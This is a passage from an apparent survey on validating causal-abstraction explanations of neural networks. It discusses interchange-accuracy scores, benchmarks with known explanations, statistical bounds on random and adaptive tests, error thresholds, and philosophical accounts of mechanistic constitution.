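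The algorithm that reads S off H1 and leaves H2 unmapped also passes. Its output depends directly on S, A, B and C. Tracing back from the output unit, we stop at H1 and C, and we also reach H2, whose inputs A and B are also direct causes. H2 belongs to no other variable's group, so the condition holds. The output unit and H2 together carry out the equation for Y, so the mechanism-level description includes H2 among the parts that do the computing, even though no variable of the algorithm stands for it.

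## Average scores, benchmarks and sampling error

Comparing an algorithm with a trained network produces one result per intervention, and researchers usually combine these results into a single number. The theory of causal abstraction has a general formula for such scores. To use it, a researcher must choose three things:

1. a function Sim that compares two high-level states and returns a number;
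2. a probability distribution P over the low-level interventions that have a high-level counterpart;
3. a statistic, such as the mean or the maximum, that summarises the results.

The score is then

score = statistic, over interventions i drawn from P, of Sim( τ(M_L(i)), M_H(ω(i)) ).

Here M_L(i) is the state of the low-level model after intervention i, and choosing an input counts as part of the intervention. The high-level model is an η-approximate abstraction of the low-level one if the score is above a cutoff η when Sim measures similarity, or below η when Sim measures distance. The definition does not specify a value for η.

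The formula gives the worst-case distance when Sim is a metric, the statistic is the maximum, and P gives every allowed intervention a positive probability. The exact probabilities don't affect the maximum. The formula gives interchange intervention accuracy when Sim is 1 for equal outputs and 0 otherwise, all base-source pairs are equally likely, and the statistic is the mean. Some other measures fit the formula less directly. The expected gap of Beckers and colleagues averages over contexts but takes the maximum over interventions, so its statistic must depend on which intervention produced each result. Rischel and Weichwald compare whole distributions of outcomes, whereas the formula compares pairs of states.

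### Adding rounded numbers

A small example shows how much these choices matter. The low-level model adds two whole numbers. The high-level model also adds two numbers but uses only multiples of ten, so the state map rounds both inputs and their sum down to multiples of ten. For 21 + 64 = 85, the state map gives 20, 60 and 80, and the high-level model correctly predicts 20 + 60 = 80. For 27 + 64 = 91, the state map gives 20, 60 and 90, but the high-level model still predicts 80.

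The high-level model is wrong by 10 whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, and otherwise it is right. If all 100 pairs of last digits are equally likely, 45 of them cause an error. We can summarise this in three ways:

| Sim | Statistic | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two sums | mean | 4.5 |
| Difference between the two sums | maximum | 10 |
| 1 if the sums are equal, 0 if not | mean | 55% |

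With a cutoff of 5 on the difference, the high-level model passes if we use the mean and fails if we use the maximum. The mean is 4.5, but no single addition is off by that amount. The distribution of inputs matters just as much. If both numbers always end in a digit from 0 to 4, the high-level model is never wrong, and if both end in a digit from 5 to 9, it is always wrong. A researcher couldn't tell from any of the three scores that the errors all come from a missing carry, and would have to look at which additions failed.

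### Ten systems with known explanations

With so many possible scores, researchers need a way to tell which ones detect false explanations. Trained networks are poor test cases because nobody knows the right explanation in advance. Méloux and colleagues therefore simulated ten systems for which they knew a correct high-level explanation, and made at least one broken version of each explanation. A good measure should give the correct explanation an error close to 0 and the broken versions a clearly larger error.

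| System | Low-level model | High-level model | One broken version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adder | Individual wires | Arithmetic on two-bit numbers | Inverts the internal carry, then corrects for it |
| Half-adder | Transistor voltages | Logic gates | Uses OR instead of XOR |
| Gas | 128 interacting particles | Ideal gas law | Gas too dense for the law |
| Predators and prey | Individual animals | Equations for population sizes | Prey reproduce 1.5 times too fast |
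| Heat in one dimension | 1,000 moving particles | Heat equation | Heat does not spread |
| Heat in two dimensions | Grid of vibrating atoms | Heat equation | Heat spreads ten times too readily |
| Magnet | Atoms with spins | Spins on a rigid grid | Spins interact twice as strongly |
| Transformer | Network compiled from a program | The program, which ranks numbers | Ranks in reverse order |
| Fly embryo | Gene network in six cells | One gene's signal activates another in neighbouring cells | Looks at the wrong cells |
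| 6502 processor | Transistors or gates | Gates or instructions | One bit stuck at 0 |

Méloux and colleagues tested more than thirty measures from four families. Observational measures compare the two models' outputs on ordinary inputs. Functional measures compare how the outputs respond when the inputs change. Information-theoretic measures compare what information the models contain, for example by checking whether a simple classifier can predict the high-level variables from the low-level states. Causal measures compare the effects of interventions.

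They rescaled every score to run from 0 to 1, and required an error of at most 0.10 for a correct explanation and at least 0.15 for a broken one. They chose these thresholds after seeing the scores, which makes the success rates somewhat optimistic. But the measures based on causal abstraction also did best at ranking broken explanations below correct ones, which doesn't depend on a threshold. Several functional and information-theoretic measures gave high errors even to correct explanations. (One of them, which compares how much each input contributes to the variance of the output, had too few samples for a fair test.)

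### The Causal Abstraction Error

Méloux and colleagues also propose a measure of their own, the Causal Abstraction Error. It is the mean distance between the two models' predictions over randomly chosen interventions, so it fits the general formula. The main difference from earlier measures is how it chooses the interventions. In the top-down version, each test has four steps:

1. Choose at random how many high-level variables to set, which ones, and their values.
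2. For each of them, choose at random a low-level setting that the state map sends to that value.
3. With some probability, also overwrite the unmapped variables with random values.
4. Run both models and measure the distance between their predictions.

The third step has no counterpart in the high-level model, so the error rises if the unmapped variables affect the result. The bottom-up version chooses low-level interventions and uses the state map to find their high-level counterparts. The two versions are zero for the same abstractions but can otherwise differ, because they weight interventions differently. With a suitable distance, the errors of two stages bound the error of their chain, as Rischel and Weichwald's do, but only if both stages' tests choose interventions on the middle model with the same probabilities.

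Méloux and colleagues constructed six further cases, each with a flaw that appears only under certain interventions:

| Flaw | Details | Detected without step 3? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden factor | An unmapped resource affects the final number of prey | No |
| Backup path | The output is M OR (a XOR b), where a and b are unmapped | No |
| Wrong intermediate value | m is 2x, but the explanation has 3x and corrects for it in the next step | Yes |
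| False mediator | x affects y directly, but the explanation has x affecting y through m | Yes |
| Wrong threshold | The explanation is wrong only when M = 1, which no input produces | Yes |
| Missing link | x affects y through m, but the explanation has x affecting y directly | Yes |

The Causal Abstraction Error was the only measure to detect all six. The backup path shows why this measure needs the third step. In ordinary runs, a and b are both 0, so the output always equals M. Setting a to 1 while M and b are 0 changes the output to 1, but the explanation still predicts 0. Setting both a and b to 1 would not reveal the path because 1 XOR 1 is 0. The unmapped variables therefore have to vary independently.

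Méloux and colleagues report that interchange accuracy detected only the false mediator and the wrong threshold. Detecting the wrong threshold is puzzling, because values copied from ordinary runs never include M = 1. The test also failed to detect the missing link, although copying values should have revealed it. In their example, m = 2x + 1 and y = 1.5m + 0.5. If we copy m from a run on x′ into a run on x, y becomes 3x′ + 2, while the explanation still predicts 3x + 2. Their implementation presumably differs from the usual interchange intervention, so these two results are poor evidence about interchange accuracy in general. Interchange accuracy should miss the other three flaws, which involve either unmapped variables or an intermediate value that the test never compares.

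### How much the tests on unmapped variables depend on the researcher

The two-copy network shows that the third step can be too weak. The earlier algorithm reads S from H1, leaves H2 unmapped and passes all 64 interchange tests. If we choose the inputs at random and set H2 to a random bit, the algorithm's output is wrong half the time when C = 1, and so in a quarter of all tests. If we set H2 in only a share q of the tests, the error is q/4. For q below 0.4, the error is under 0.10 and the algorithm would count as valid by the benchmark's threshold. Reporting the error separately for tests that set unmapped variables would avoid this problem.

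Researchers can also exempt variables from the third step by declaring them internal. Méloux and colleagues did this with the wires between logic gates, which is reasonable, because overwriting a wire in the middle of a computation should change the result. But H2 is also in the middle of a computation, and if we declared it internal, the error would be 0.

At most two of the ten systems have unmapped variables that are not exempt; the exact number is unclear because the paper gives conflicting descriptions of the adder. The evidence that tests on unmapped variables are necessary therefore comes mainly from the hidden factor and the backup path, which Méloux and colleagues designed to require such tests. Those two cases prove that a measure without these tests can miss a real flaw, but they don't show how often this happens in trained networks.

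### Detection with thirty interventions

The Causal Abstraction Error rises as an explanation gets worse. At low density, the ideal gas law predicted the pressure of the simulated gas with an error of 0.023, and the van der Waals equation, which corrects for particle size and attraction, had an error of 0.014. At higher densities the ideal gas law got worse first, and eventually both errors were close to 1. The ideal gas law had the lower error for volume (0.040 against 0.052) and temperature (0.028 against 0.044), although Méloux and colleagues describe the van der Waals equation as slightly more accurate in most conditions at low density. Each of these scores comes from only ten samples, so the differences may be due to chance.

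To find out how many interventions are enough, they repeatedly calculated the error of a correct explanation and of a broken one, drawing a new random sample of interventions each time, and tested whether the two sets of scores differed. For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to detect the difference almost every time. The gas needed larger samples because its scores varied more. For the wrong threshold, tests on unmapped variables made detection slower because the random values also raised the error of the correct explanation.

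This result does not show that 30 interventions can validate an algorithm for a trained network, because the comparison used 100 scores for each explanation and required a correct explanation to compare with. The number of interventions needed also depends on how often the false explanation fails. In another experiment, Méloux and colleagues compiled transformers that rank lists of 2 to 15 numbers. The false explanation was wrong only when the first number was the smallest, which happens in 1/ℓ of lists of length ℓ. The number of interventions needed to detect this with 95% probability grew in proportion to ℓ. They estimate about 2.5ℓ, but the exact figure for long lists is closer to 3ℓ.

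### What random tests can establish

The same calculation gives a general bound. Suppose an algorithm fails on a share p of interventions. The probability that it passes n independent random tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

If n tests produce no failures, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the rate were higher, the probability of at least one failure would be more than 95%. The bound is about 10% after 30 tests without a failure and about 1% after 300. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

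The bound applies only to the distribution from which the researcher drew the interventions. In the two-copy network, copying H1 and H2 together never reaches the mixed states, where the algorithm fails half the time, no matter how many tests we run. Even if 2% of tests did reach them, the overall failure rate would be only 1%, and there would be about a 74% chance that 30 tests would all pass.

The tests also have to be independent. A researcher can form 10,000 base-source pairs from 100 inputs, but at most 50 of them can be chosen so that no two pairs share an input. If the network behaves differently on a rare kind of input that is not among the 100, none of the pairs will reveal it.

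Many tests may also be uninformative. Only 24 of the two-copy network's 64 pairs change S, so about 112 of 300 random tests would be informative. If all of them pass, the bound on the failure rate among informative tests is about 2.7% rather than 1%.

For scores that can take any value between 0 and 1, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives a range around the sample mean. With 95% confidence, the true mean is within

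√( ln(40) / (2n) )

of the sample mean. This is about 0.25 for 30 tests and 0.08 for 300, and it takes 738 tests to get it down to 0.05. No such calculation bounds the largest gap, since an error can be as rare as we like.

### Stopping early and looking for failures

These bounds assume the researcher chose n in advance. Researchers often check the results as they come in and stop once the score looks good, or change the tests to look for failures. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives bounds that remain valid in both cases.

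The simplest method divides the permitted 5% chance of error among all possible sample sizes. The bound at sample size n gets a share of 0.05 × 6/(π²n²), and these shares add up to 0.05. With 95% probability, the bounds then hold at every sample size at once, so they are valid whenever the researcher stops. However, the range is wider. After 300 tests, it extends 0.16 on either side of the sample mean instead of 0.08.

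Asiaee gets tighter bounds from a method based on betting. For each possible failure rate m, imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets against m being the true rate. After each test, the gambler's money is multiplied by

1 + λ(B − m),

where B is 1 if the test failed and 0 if it passed, and the gambler chooses the bet λ before seeing the result. If m really is the failure rate, the bets are fair, and the probability of ever having 20 units or more is at most 5%. So we can reject every m for which the gambler's money reaches 20.

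Suppose we want to rule out a failure rate of 10%, and every test passes. Asiaee limits λ to between −1/2 and 1/2. Betting −1/2 each time multiplies the money by 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.05 per test, so it reaches 20 after 62 tests. In the experiments, comparing a network with itself took 64 tests to rule out a failure rate above 10%, slightly more than 62 because the gambler starts with a bet of 0 and increases it gradually. Ruling out a rate above 5% took 125 tests. The method based on Hoeffding's inequality needed 889 tests for 10% and 4,172 for 5%.

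If no test fails, the 3/n rule needs about 30 tests to give a bound of 10%. A gambler who staked everything on each test would also need about 30, but would lose it all at the first failure. Limiting λ roughly doubles the number of tests needed in the best case, but the bound can then still be established after occasional failures.

The experiments used a network that recognises handwritten digits. Asiaee made simplified versions that kept some of the 512 units in one layer. In each test, every kept unit had probability p of having its value replaced by its value on another image. The test then checked whether the full and simplified networks gave the same answer. One version kept the 256 units whose activations varied most. At p = 0.1, it agreed with the full network in an estimated 99.0% of tests, and 64 tests were enough to establish agreement of at least 90%. At p = 0.5, the estimate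 fell to 68.9%, and none of the twelve reported versions could reach 90%. Both figures for the 256-unit version are sound estimates, but 99% agreement is hard to interpret without the value of p.

A researcher who looks for failures will find more of them than random tests would, which makes the plain average too pessimistic. Asiaee corrects for this by weighting each result by

(probability of the intervention under the original distribution) / (probability with which the researcher chose it).

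Suppose again that mixed states make up 2% of interventions on the two-copy network, and half of them cause a failure. We flip a coin before each test. On heads we choose from the original distribution, and on tails we choose a mixed state. Mixed states then make up 51% of the tests, and 25.5% of all tests fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.02/0.51, or about 0.039, and 0.255 × 0.039 gives the correct failure rate of 1%. Because half the tests come from the original distribution, no weight can exceed 2.

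This makes the targeted search valid, but not necessarily faster. Random sampling took a median of 88 tests to establish that one abstraction agreed with the network in less than 70% of tests, while a method that learned from earlier failures took 118. Random sampling took 1,217 tests to establish that another abstraction agreed in at least 90%, and the learning method took 3,800. Each median comes from only five runs.

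Researchers who test many algorithms or alignments and report the best one must also correct for the number of candidates, which they can do by dividing the permitted 5% by that number. For 1,000 candidates, the bound after n tests without a failure becomes ln(20,000)/n, or about 10/n, so 300 such tests are consistent with a failure rate of up to 3.3%. This correction doesn't work for a search that trains a rotation, because it considers infinitely many candidates, so the researcher has to evaluate the final rotation on pairs not used in the search.

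Even a tight bound may not identify the parts of a mechanism. Asiaee also studied circuits of attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to choose the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. The test changes the sentence so that the model loses its preference for the right name, then restores the activations of the chosen heads and measures how much of the preference returns. A circuit of 13 heads restored 97.2%, and one of only 3 heads restored 96.4%. Establishing that each restored at least 90% took 102 tests for the larger circuit and 110 for the smaller one. These results are strong evidence that both circuits have a large effect, but they don't show whether the other ten heads belong to the mechanism.

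### Certifying agreement among candidates

Random tests are inefficient when two explanations disagree only in rare cases. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, instead choose interventions on which the candidate explanations disagree. Their method works as follows:

1. Start with all the candidate models that fit the ordinary runs.
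2. Find an allowed intervention for which two remaining candidates predict different results.
3. Carry it out on the real system, and remove every candidate that predicted the wrong result.
4. Repeat until no allowed intervention within a chosen cost separates any two remaining candidates.

The cost measures how far an intervention departs from the observed state. If the true model is among the candidates, step 3 never removes it. At the end, all the remaining candidates agree on every allowed intervention within the cost limit, so they all match the true model there. Unlike a bound from random tests, this guarantee covers rare interventions and has no failure rate. For continuous quantities, the remaining candidates match the true model up to a chosen tolerance.

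The method is reliable only if the true model is among the candidates. Suppose we consider only two explanations of the two-copy network, Y = H1 XOR C and Y = H2 XOR C. Both fit all eight inputs. Setting H1 to 1 on (0, 0, 0) separates them, because the first predicts 1 and the second predicts 0. The network outputs 1, so we remove the second. The method then stops because only one candidate is left, but that candidate is also wrong. If we set H1 to 1 on (0, 0, 1), it predicts 0, and the network outputs 1. If we had included the true equation, which uses H1 when C = 0 and H2 when C = 1, the method would have had to run a test that separates it from the first explanation.

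Khanzadeh and colleagues tested the method on networks that take three handwritten digits as input. The first digit determines whether the network should use the left or the right digit, and the output should indicate whether that digit is at least 5. In the images available for choosing the candidates, large digits were always reddish and small digits greenish, so a network could use either shape or colour. Ordinary networks trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited a single digit, the networks' outputs differed from those of the shape rule 26% of the time. More images of the same kind could not have revealed this, because the shape and colour rules give the same answer on all of them.

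The main test used networks in which a single unit represents each digit, so the alignment was known. The method needed an average of 13.6 image edits to certify what a network was using on a given image. The true model was among the candidates for 96% of images. In all 1,728 runs on those images, the remaining candidates agreed with the network, within the tolerance, on every allowed intervention. On the other images, 12% of the certificates were wrong. Networks that spread a variable over many units would first need a learned alignment, which could be wrong.

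They also built three networks that bypass the unit for the first digit and use a separate copy of the information. In every candidate, this unit affects the output, so all of them were wrong. When the researchers only edited images, the certificates were correct, because some candidates still predicted the networks' behaviour. When they also set the unit directly, with the larger of their cost limits, 97% of runs ended with a wrong certificate. The candidates all made the same prediction about the unit's effect, so testing it would not have helped the method choose between them.

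To catch such errors, Khanzadeh and colleagues recommend comparing the remaining candidates with the network on some randomly chosen interventions. Twenty such interventions exposed 69% of the wrong certificates. If the candidates are wrong on a share ρ of interventions, discovering this with probability 1 − β takes about ln(1/β)/ρ random tests. For a probability of 95% this is about 3/ρ, the same rule as before, so 20 tests reliably expose only candidates that are wrong on about 15% of interventions or more.

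## What error threshold would license a constitution claim

The worst-case definition leaves the tolerance α to the modeller, and the general formula for average scores leaves the cutoff η open, so researchers who study trained networks have to decide when a score is high enough. Wu and colleagues write that "we are licensed to claim" that an algorithm faithfully interprets a network if its causal mechanisms abstract those of the network under some alignment. Yet they accept two algorithms for Alpaca that disagree with it on a tenth or more of the interventions. *Arithmetic in the Wild* likewise requires agreement on every pair in its definition but reports the proportion of pairs that agree. Both definitions are exact, and neither paper gives a rule for deciding how much partial agreement is enough.

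### Scores that researchers have accepted

Two papers give verdicts on particular scores. The figures are for the best layer or position.

| Source | Claim about the network | Interchange accuracy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Alpaca stores one or two bits about the price bounds | 90% and 86% | Accepted |
| Wu and colleagues | Alpaca stores the interval, or its midpoint | 72% and 70% | Rejected |
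| Mueller and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B stores the answer to a multiple-choice question, and the answer's position | 99% and 84% | "Strong evidence" |
| Mueller and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B stores a carry in two-digit addition | 65% | A failed alignment, as Sutter and colleagues read it |

Any cutoff between 72% and 84% would give the same verdicts, but neither paper proposes one. Other papers do name cutoffs. Asiaee tests whether agreement reaches 90%, 95% or 99% but doesn't argue for these numbers. Méloux and colleagues chose their limit of 0.10 after seeing the scores.

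Wu and colleagues accept a score below 100% because they expect Alpaca's mistakes to lower it. The algorithms are always right, while Alpaca answers only 85% of the prompts correctly. But when they kept only prompts that Alpaca answers correctly, the score of the two-bit algorithm rose only from 86% to 88%. Alpaca's ordinary mistakes therefore seem to explain little of the shortfall, although copying may cause mistakes of its own.

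### Zero error on a declared set

The strictest standard is to state the allowed interventions and require agreement on all of them. Wu and colleagues say that a score of 100% would identify a correct causal structure, though perhaps not the only correct one. This standard is supported by a theorem and doesn't require an arbitrary threshold.

Researchers can rarely establish that an abstraction has zero error, because n random tests without a failure only bound the failure rate at about 3/n. Requiring zero error is also brittle, because one failed intervention counts as total failure. Pîslar and colleagues consider early work too rigid for this reason, since it looked for the largest set of inputs on which an abstraction held perfectly.

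Zero error can also be too easy to reach. Pîslar and colleagues include a trivial algorithm for adding three numbers, whose only intermediate variable is the total. It scored 100% at every layer of GPT-2 small, but it doesn't show how the network adds. In the two-copy network, the claim that H1, H2 and the inert unit H3 together carry S also passes all 64 tests, because copying all three has the same effect as copying only H1 and H2.

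### A fixed cutoff and its baseline

A cutoff such as 90% allows occasional failures, but how much a pass shows depends on how often false claims would also pass. In Asiaee's experiments with handwritten digits, a simplified network that kept a random half of the hidden units still agreed with the full network in 95.4% of tests when each kept unit's value had a 10% chance of being replaced. It would pass a 90% cutoff, even though choosing units at random gives no reason to think they are the mechanism.

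The same can happen to a single inert unit. Suppose the inputs A and B of the two-copy network are each 1 with probability 0.2, independently. S is then 1 on only 4% of inputs, and it differs between base and source in 2 × 0.04 × 0.96 = 7.7% of pairs. Copying H3 automatically passes the test on the remaining pairs, so it scores 92.3%.

To correct for this, we can measure how far a score has moved from the baseline towards perfect agreement:

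rescaled score = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

With equally likely inputs, H1 alone scores 81.25% and the inert unit scores 62.5%. Copying H1 therefore covers 18.75 of the 37.5 percentage points between the inert unit's score and perfect agreement, a rescaled score of 50%. H1 also scores 50% on the 24 pairs where S differs, because rescaling removes the effect of tests that pass automatically. If a share b of the tests pass automatically and a share q of the rest succeed, the raw score is b + (1 − b)q and the rescaled score is q. A raw score of 90% here rescales to only 73%.

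Mueller and colleagues use a formula of this kind for circuits. They measure how much higher the network scores one answer than another. They set 0 at the difference that remains when every component is ablated and 1 at the difference in the full network.

For Alpaca, Wu and colleagues estimated baselines by copying along random directions. We can rescale their scores by counting either 100% or Alpaca's own accuracy of 85% as perfect.

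| Algorithm stores | Score | Baseline | Rescaled to 100% | Rescaled to 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bit | 0.90 | about 0.50 | 80% | 114% |
| Two bits | 0.86 | about 0.50 | 72% | 103% |
| The interval | 0.72 | about 0.60 | 30% | 48% |
| The midpoint | 0.70 | about 0.60 | 25% | 40% |

Rescaling strengthens the case for the two accepted algorithms by widening the gap between storing two bits and storing the interval from 14 points to 42. Some values exceed 100% because copying sometimes puts the network into a better state than it reached by itself, so task accuracy is not a strict upper limit.

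Random directions are a lenient baseline, because the reported directions come from a search. Wu and colleagues therefore ran the same search on a network with random weights, which cannot do the task. The alignments it found scored up to 69%, about as much as always giving the most frequent answer (66%). The search could also make the random network favour the words "dog" and "give" instead of "yes" and "no". These alignments fell to 0% on changed prompts, whereas the one for Alpaca's single bit scored 95% on a pair of price bounds that the search had not used. With more flexible alignment maps, the baseline can come so close to 100% that a trained network can hardly score higher.

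Requiring a margin over the baseline does not settle how large the margin should be. Any reliable margin shows that the copied values carry some relevant information. H1 alone has a margin of almost 19 points, but it does not carry S by itself.

### Comparison with rivals, and error small enough for a use

Researchers can avoid an absolute cutoff by asking whether an algorithm has a lower error than its rivals. The comparison is most precise when all are tested on the same interventions. Asiaee compared a network that merges units with one that removes units at random, and found that their rates of agreement with the full network differed by 0.033. Hoeffding's inequality gave a margin of error of 0.067, so the difference could have been due to chance. The betting method gave a margin of 0.016, small enough to establish the difference.

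The score also depends on how one measures disagreement. When each unit had a 50% chance of being replaced, one simplified network had a fidelity of 67.4% when Asiaee counted changed answers, but 57.8% under a measure based on the KL divergence. When the chance was 20% or less, the choice of measure made no detectable difference.

An algorithm can win such a comparison and still be wrong. The claim that H1 alone carries S scores 81.25%, against 62.5% for the claim that the hidden pair carries T, yet both are wrong. Khanzadeh and colleagues use a stronger form of the standard, in which researchers keep intervening until all remaining candidates agree, but this also depends on the true model being among the candidates.

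An error threshold is better justified when it is based on a stated use of the algorithm. Suppose running a network costs $1, consulting the algorithm is free, and acting on a wrong prediction costs $20. Relying on the algorithm is then cheaper than running the network as long as the algorithm is wrong less than 5% of the time.

A use can also determine which errors matter. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026), an earlier paper by Asiaee, gives a bound for people who need only the network's final answer. A network assigns each possible answer a score, and the highest score wins. If the simplified model changes no score by more than ε, and the winner leads by more than 2ε, the answer stays the same, because the winner can lose at most ε and any other answer can gain at most ε. So, for any ε,

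P(answers differ) ≤ P(lead ≤ 2ε) + P(some score changes by more than ε).

For example, if the lead is 1 or less after 2% of interventions, and at least one score changes by more than 0.5 after 1% of them, the answers differ after at most 3% of interventions. This might be accurate enough for someone who needs only the answers, but not for someone who needs the probabilities behind them.

These thresholds license relying on an algorithm for a particular purpose. They can't settle a constitution claim, because they depend on how serious the consequences of error are, which has no bearing on whether H1 is part of the mechanism.

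### Why low error does not establish parthood

*A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* emphasises that Craver's account of mutual manipulability treats being a part as a separate condition from the two conditions about interventions. Baumgartner and Gebharter raised a well-known objection to how these conditions fit together. To show that one variable affects another, an ideal intervention must change the first without reaching the second by a separate route. But a mechanism's overall behaviour consists of what its parts do, so any action that changes the behaviour also changes some part at the same moment, and not by way of the behaviour. Philosophers call an intervention that directly changes two variables at once fat-handed. Top-down experiments can therefore never show constitution if only ideal interventions count, but relaxing that standard carelessly turns constitution into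 a kind of causation.

Krickel discusses replies that turn the objection into a criterion. If bottom-up and top-down experiments both succeed, and nobody can find a way to change the phenomenon without also directly changing some of its candidate parts, constitution would explain this failure. The evidence is indirect and involves no error threshold. *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* argues more bluntly that scientists perform mutual manipulations all the time, so an argument that such manipulations are impossible must contain a mistake.

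Causal abstraction avoids the problem because S and the units H1 and H2 never appear as separate variables in the same model. Setting S in the algorithm and setting H1 and H2 in the network are two descriptions of one action, and the intervention map connects them. For the same reason, agreement between the models is not by itself a part-whole relation.

In 2021, Craver, Glennan and Povich revised the account in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*. On the revised account, an entity or activity is constitutively relevant when it is part of the mechanism responsible for the phenomenon. Experimenters look for what lies causally between the phenomenon's starting conditions and its result, as the worm's touch neuron lies between the tap and the retreat. They therefore don't need to intervene on the whole separately from its parts. Baumgartner and Casini object that the revised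 theory makes constitutive explanation a kind of causal explanation, does not specify which things are not components, and leaves the meaning of "causally between" unclear. *Rethinking interlevel experiments* similarly argues that the revision reduces constitution to causal mediation, the passing on of an effect.

If this reduction is acceptable, parthood is easy to test in the two-copy network. H1 and H2 pass effects from the inputs to the output, and H3 doesn't. The test requires a reliable effect but not an accurate algorithm. In a trained network, though, almost every unit may have a tiny effect on the output, so nearly every unit would count as a component unless researchers also set a minimum effect size, which would be a different threshold from one on the algorithm's error.

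The following table counts a hidden unit as a part if it can affect the output.

| Units said to carry S | Interchange score | Rescaled score | Named units that are parts | Parts that are named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1, H2 | 100% | 100% | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| H1, H2, H3 | 100% | 100% | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
| H1 | 81.25% | 50% | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| H3 | 62.5% | 0% | 0 of 1 | 0 of 2 |

A group with a perfect score can include a unit that is not a part, and a unit can have a mediocre score even though it is certainly a part. We can detect that H3 is superfluous because dropping it from the group leaves the score unchanged. Dropping units until the score falls does not fully solve the problem, because it would also remove one of two parts that can each do the job alone, such as a person's kidneys.

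Mueller and colleagues trained a network to contain a known circuit, so they could check directly whether each method identified the right connections. They measured how often each method ranked a connection in the circuit above one outside it. Testing connections one at a time scored 0.28, worse than chance, while a gradient-based approximation scored 0.81. But in GPT-2 small, the circuits found by these two methods matched the full network's behaviour almost equally well, at distances of 0.02 and 0.03, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. Although this comparison involves two different networks, and the slower method was run on fewer examples, it suggests that a small distance is weak evidence that a method has found the right connections.

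Sutter and colleagues check learned directions without relying on the score. They move a network's activations to many points in the plane of two learned coordinates and record the output at each point. For real subject-verb agreement, sentences with singular and plural subjects already lie in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs, respectively. For parasite features, ordinary inputs lie in an area where moving them does not change the output, and the output changes along a direction perpendicular to the one that separates those inputs. The agreement coordinates therefore plausibly play the same role in undisturbed runs as under intervention, while the coordinates for parasite features do not.

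### Whether constitution has degrees

One possible answer is that constitution is all-or-nothing, and that any error is in our description. Baumgartner and Casini discuss Craver's standard that a good constitutive explanation includes all and only the constituents. An explanation can be closer to or further from this standard, even though each unit either is or is not a constituent. The last two columns of the table measure how close an explanation comes.

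On this view, the claim that a unit is a component should be judged by how strong the evidence is that the unit makes a difference of the right kind, not by whether algorithmic error falls below some threshold. In the two-copy network, a single successful intervention on H1 shows that H1 affects the output, even though the algorithm that reads S from H1 alone fails 12 of 64 tests. Those failures show that the algorithm is an incomplete description of the network.

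A different answer starts from scientific practice. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern regard most high-level models in science as approximate, and descriptions of mechanisms routinely ignore friction, noise and rare disturbances. An algorithm could similarly describe what certain units do when other units don't interfere. We should then expect some error, and how much is acceptable depends on whether researchers can explain the deviations. Finding an altered network that fits the algorithm exactly is not enough, because such a network always exists for a constructive state map.

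Millière and Buckner describe the danger of this approach in linguistics. Linguists in Chomsky's tradition attribute many slips to limits of memory or attention rather than gaps in a speaker's knowledge of grammar. Such explanations need independent evidence, because otherwise a theorist can use them to save any theory from any failure.

In the Alpaca study, Wu and colleagues tried to supply such evidence by repeating the test of the two-bit algorithm on 1,000 prompts that Alpaca answers wrongly. The algorithm scored 71%, and the pattern of scores across layers and positions correlated at 0.84 with the original one. Wu and colleagues suggest that Alpaca uses the same mechanism on these prompts and narrowly misses the right answer, and they stress that 71% is far above its accuracy on them, which is 0% by construction. But because there are only two answers, an alignment that does nothing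 still passes whenever copying should flip the correct answer. For example, if Alpaca wrongly answers "yes" and copying should change the correct answer from "no" to "yes", the unchanged "yes" counts as a pass. This probably happens about half the time, so the fair baseline is closer to 50% than to 0%, and the correlation is better evidence than the 71% score.

If idealisation is legitimate, a threshold should depend on what causes the errors as well as on how many there are. An error of 10% with one known cause may be harmless, while an unexplained error of 1% may be serious if it affects the inputs of most interest.

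H1 has a rescaled score of 50%. It fully determines the output when C = 0 and has no effect when C = 1, but a unit whose copied value took effect in a random half of all tests would have the same score. Stating the inputs on which H1 matters is therefore more informative than calling it half a component.

### Narrowing the claim to some inputs

Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an interpretation that succeeds on 70% of interventions is mostly right or could be completely misleading. In *Combining Causal Models*, they assign different inputs to different algorithms, and only the assigned algorithm's intermediate variables are active on a given input. Inputs that no informative algorithm fits go to the trivial algorithm. They define the strength of a hypothesis as the share of inputs assigned to informative algorithms, and its faithfulness as its interchange accuracy. Increasing one usually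 reduces the other.

To find the regions, they first test each algorithm on all pairs of inputs. They then build a region for each algorithm, starting with the inputs that agree with the most others and stopping before accuracy falls below a chosen threshold. They assign the largest region to its algorithm and repeat the procedure on the remaining inputs.

They tried this on a version of GPT-2 small that they had trained to evaluate logical expressions such as NOT (NOT X AND Y), with 64 possible inputs. The network might evaluate the expression from the inside out, or it might first move the outer NOT inwards, which turns this example into X OR NOT Y. In the tenth layer, each single algorithm they compared covered at most half of the inputs at 100% faithfulness. One combination of algorithms covered 75%. Another covered 88% by combining an algorithm that stores the operator in front of X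 with one that stores X after both operators have applied to it.

These regions are too large to have arisen by chance. If each pair of 64 inputs agreed independently with probability 0.8, the largest set in which every pair agreed would contain only about 18 inputs, or 28%. The results also count against a low cutoff. At a threshold of 80%, every algorithm, alone or in combination, covered all the inputs, so that threshold could not have distinguished between them.

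*Bucketing the Good Apples* keeps a single algorithm and looks for the inputs on which it holds. The method has four steps:

1. Keep only inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find an alignment in the usual way.
3. Connect two inputs if copying succeeds in both directions between them, and look for a large set in which at least 98% of pairs are connected.
4. Train a classifier to predict which unseen inputs belong to this set.

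The 98% allows for a few failed interventions that would otherwise break up a coherent region.

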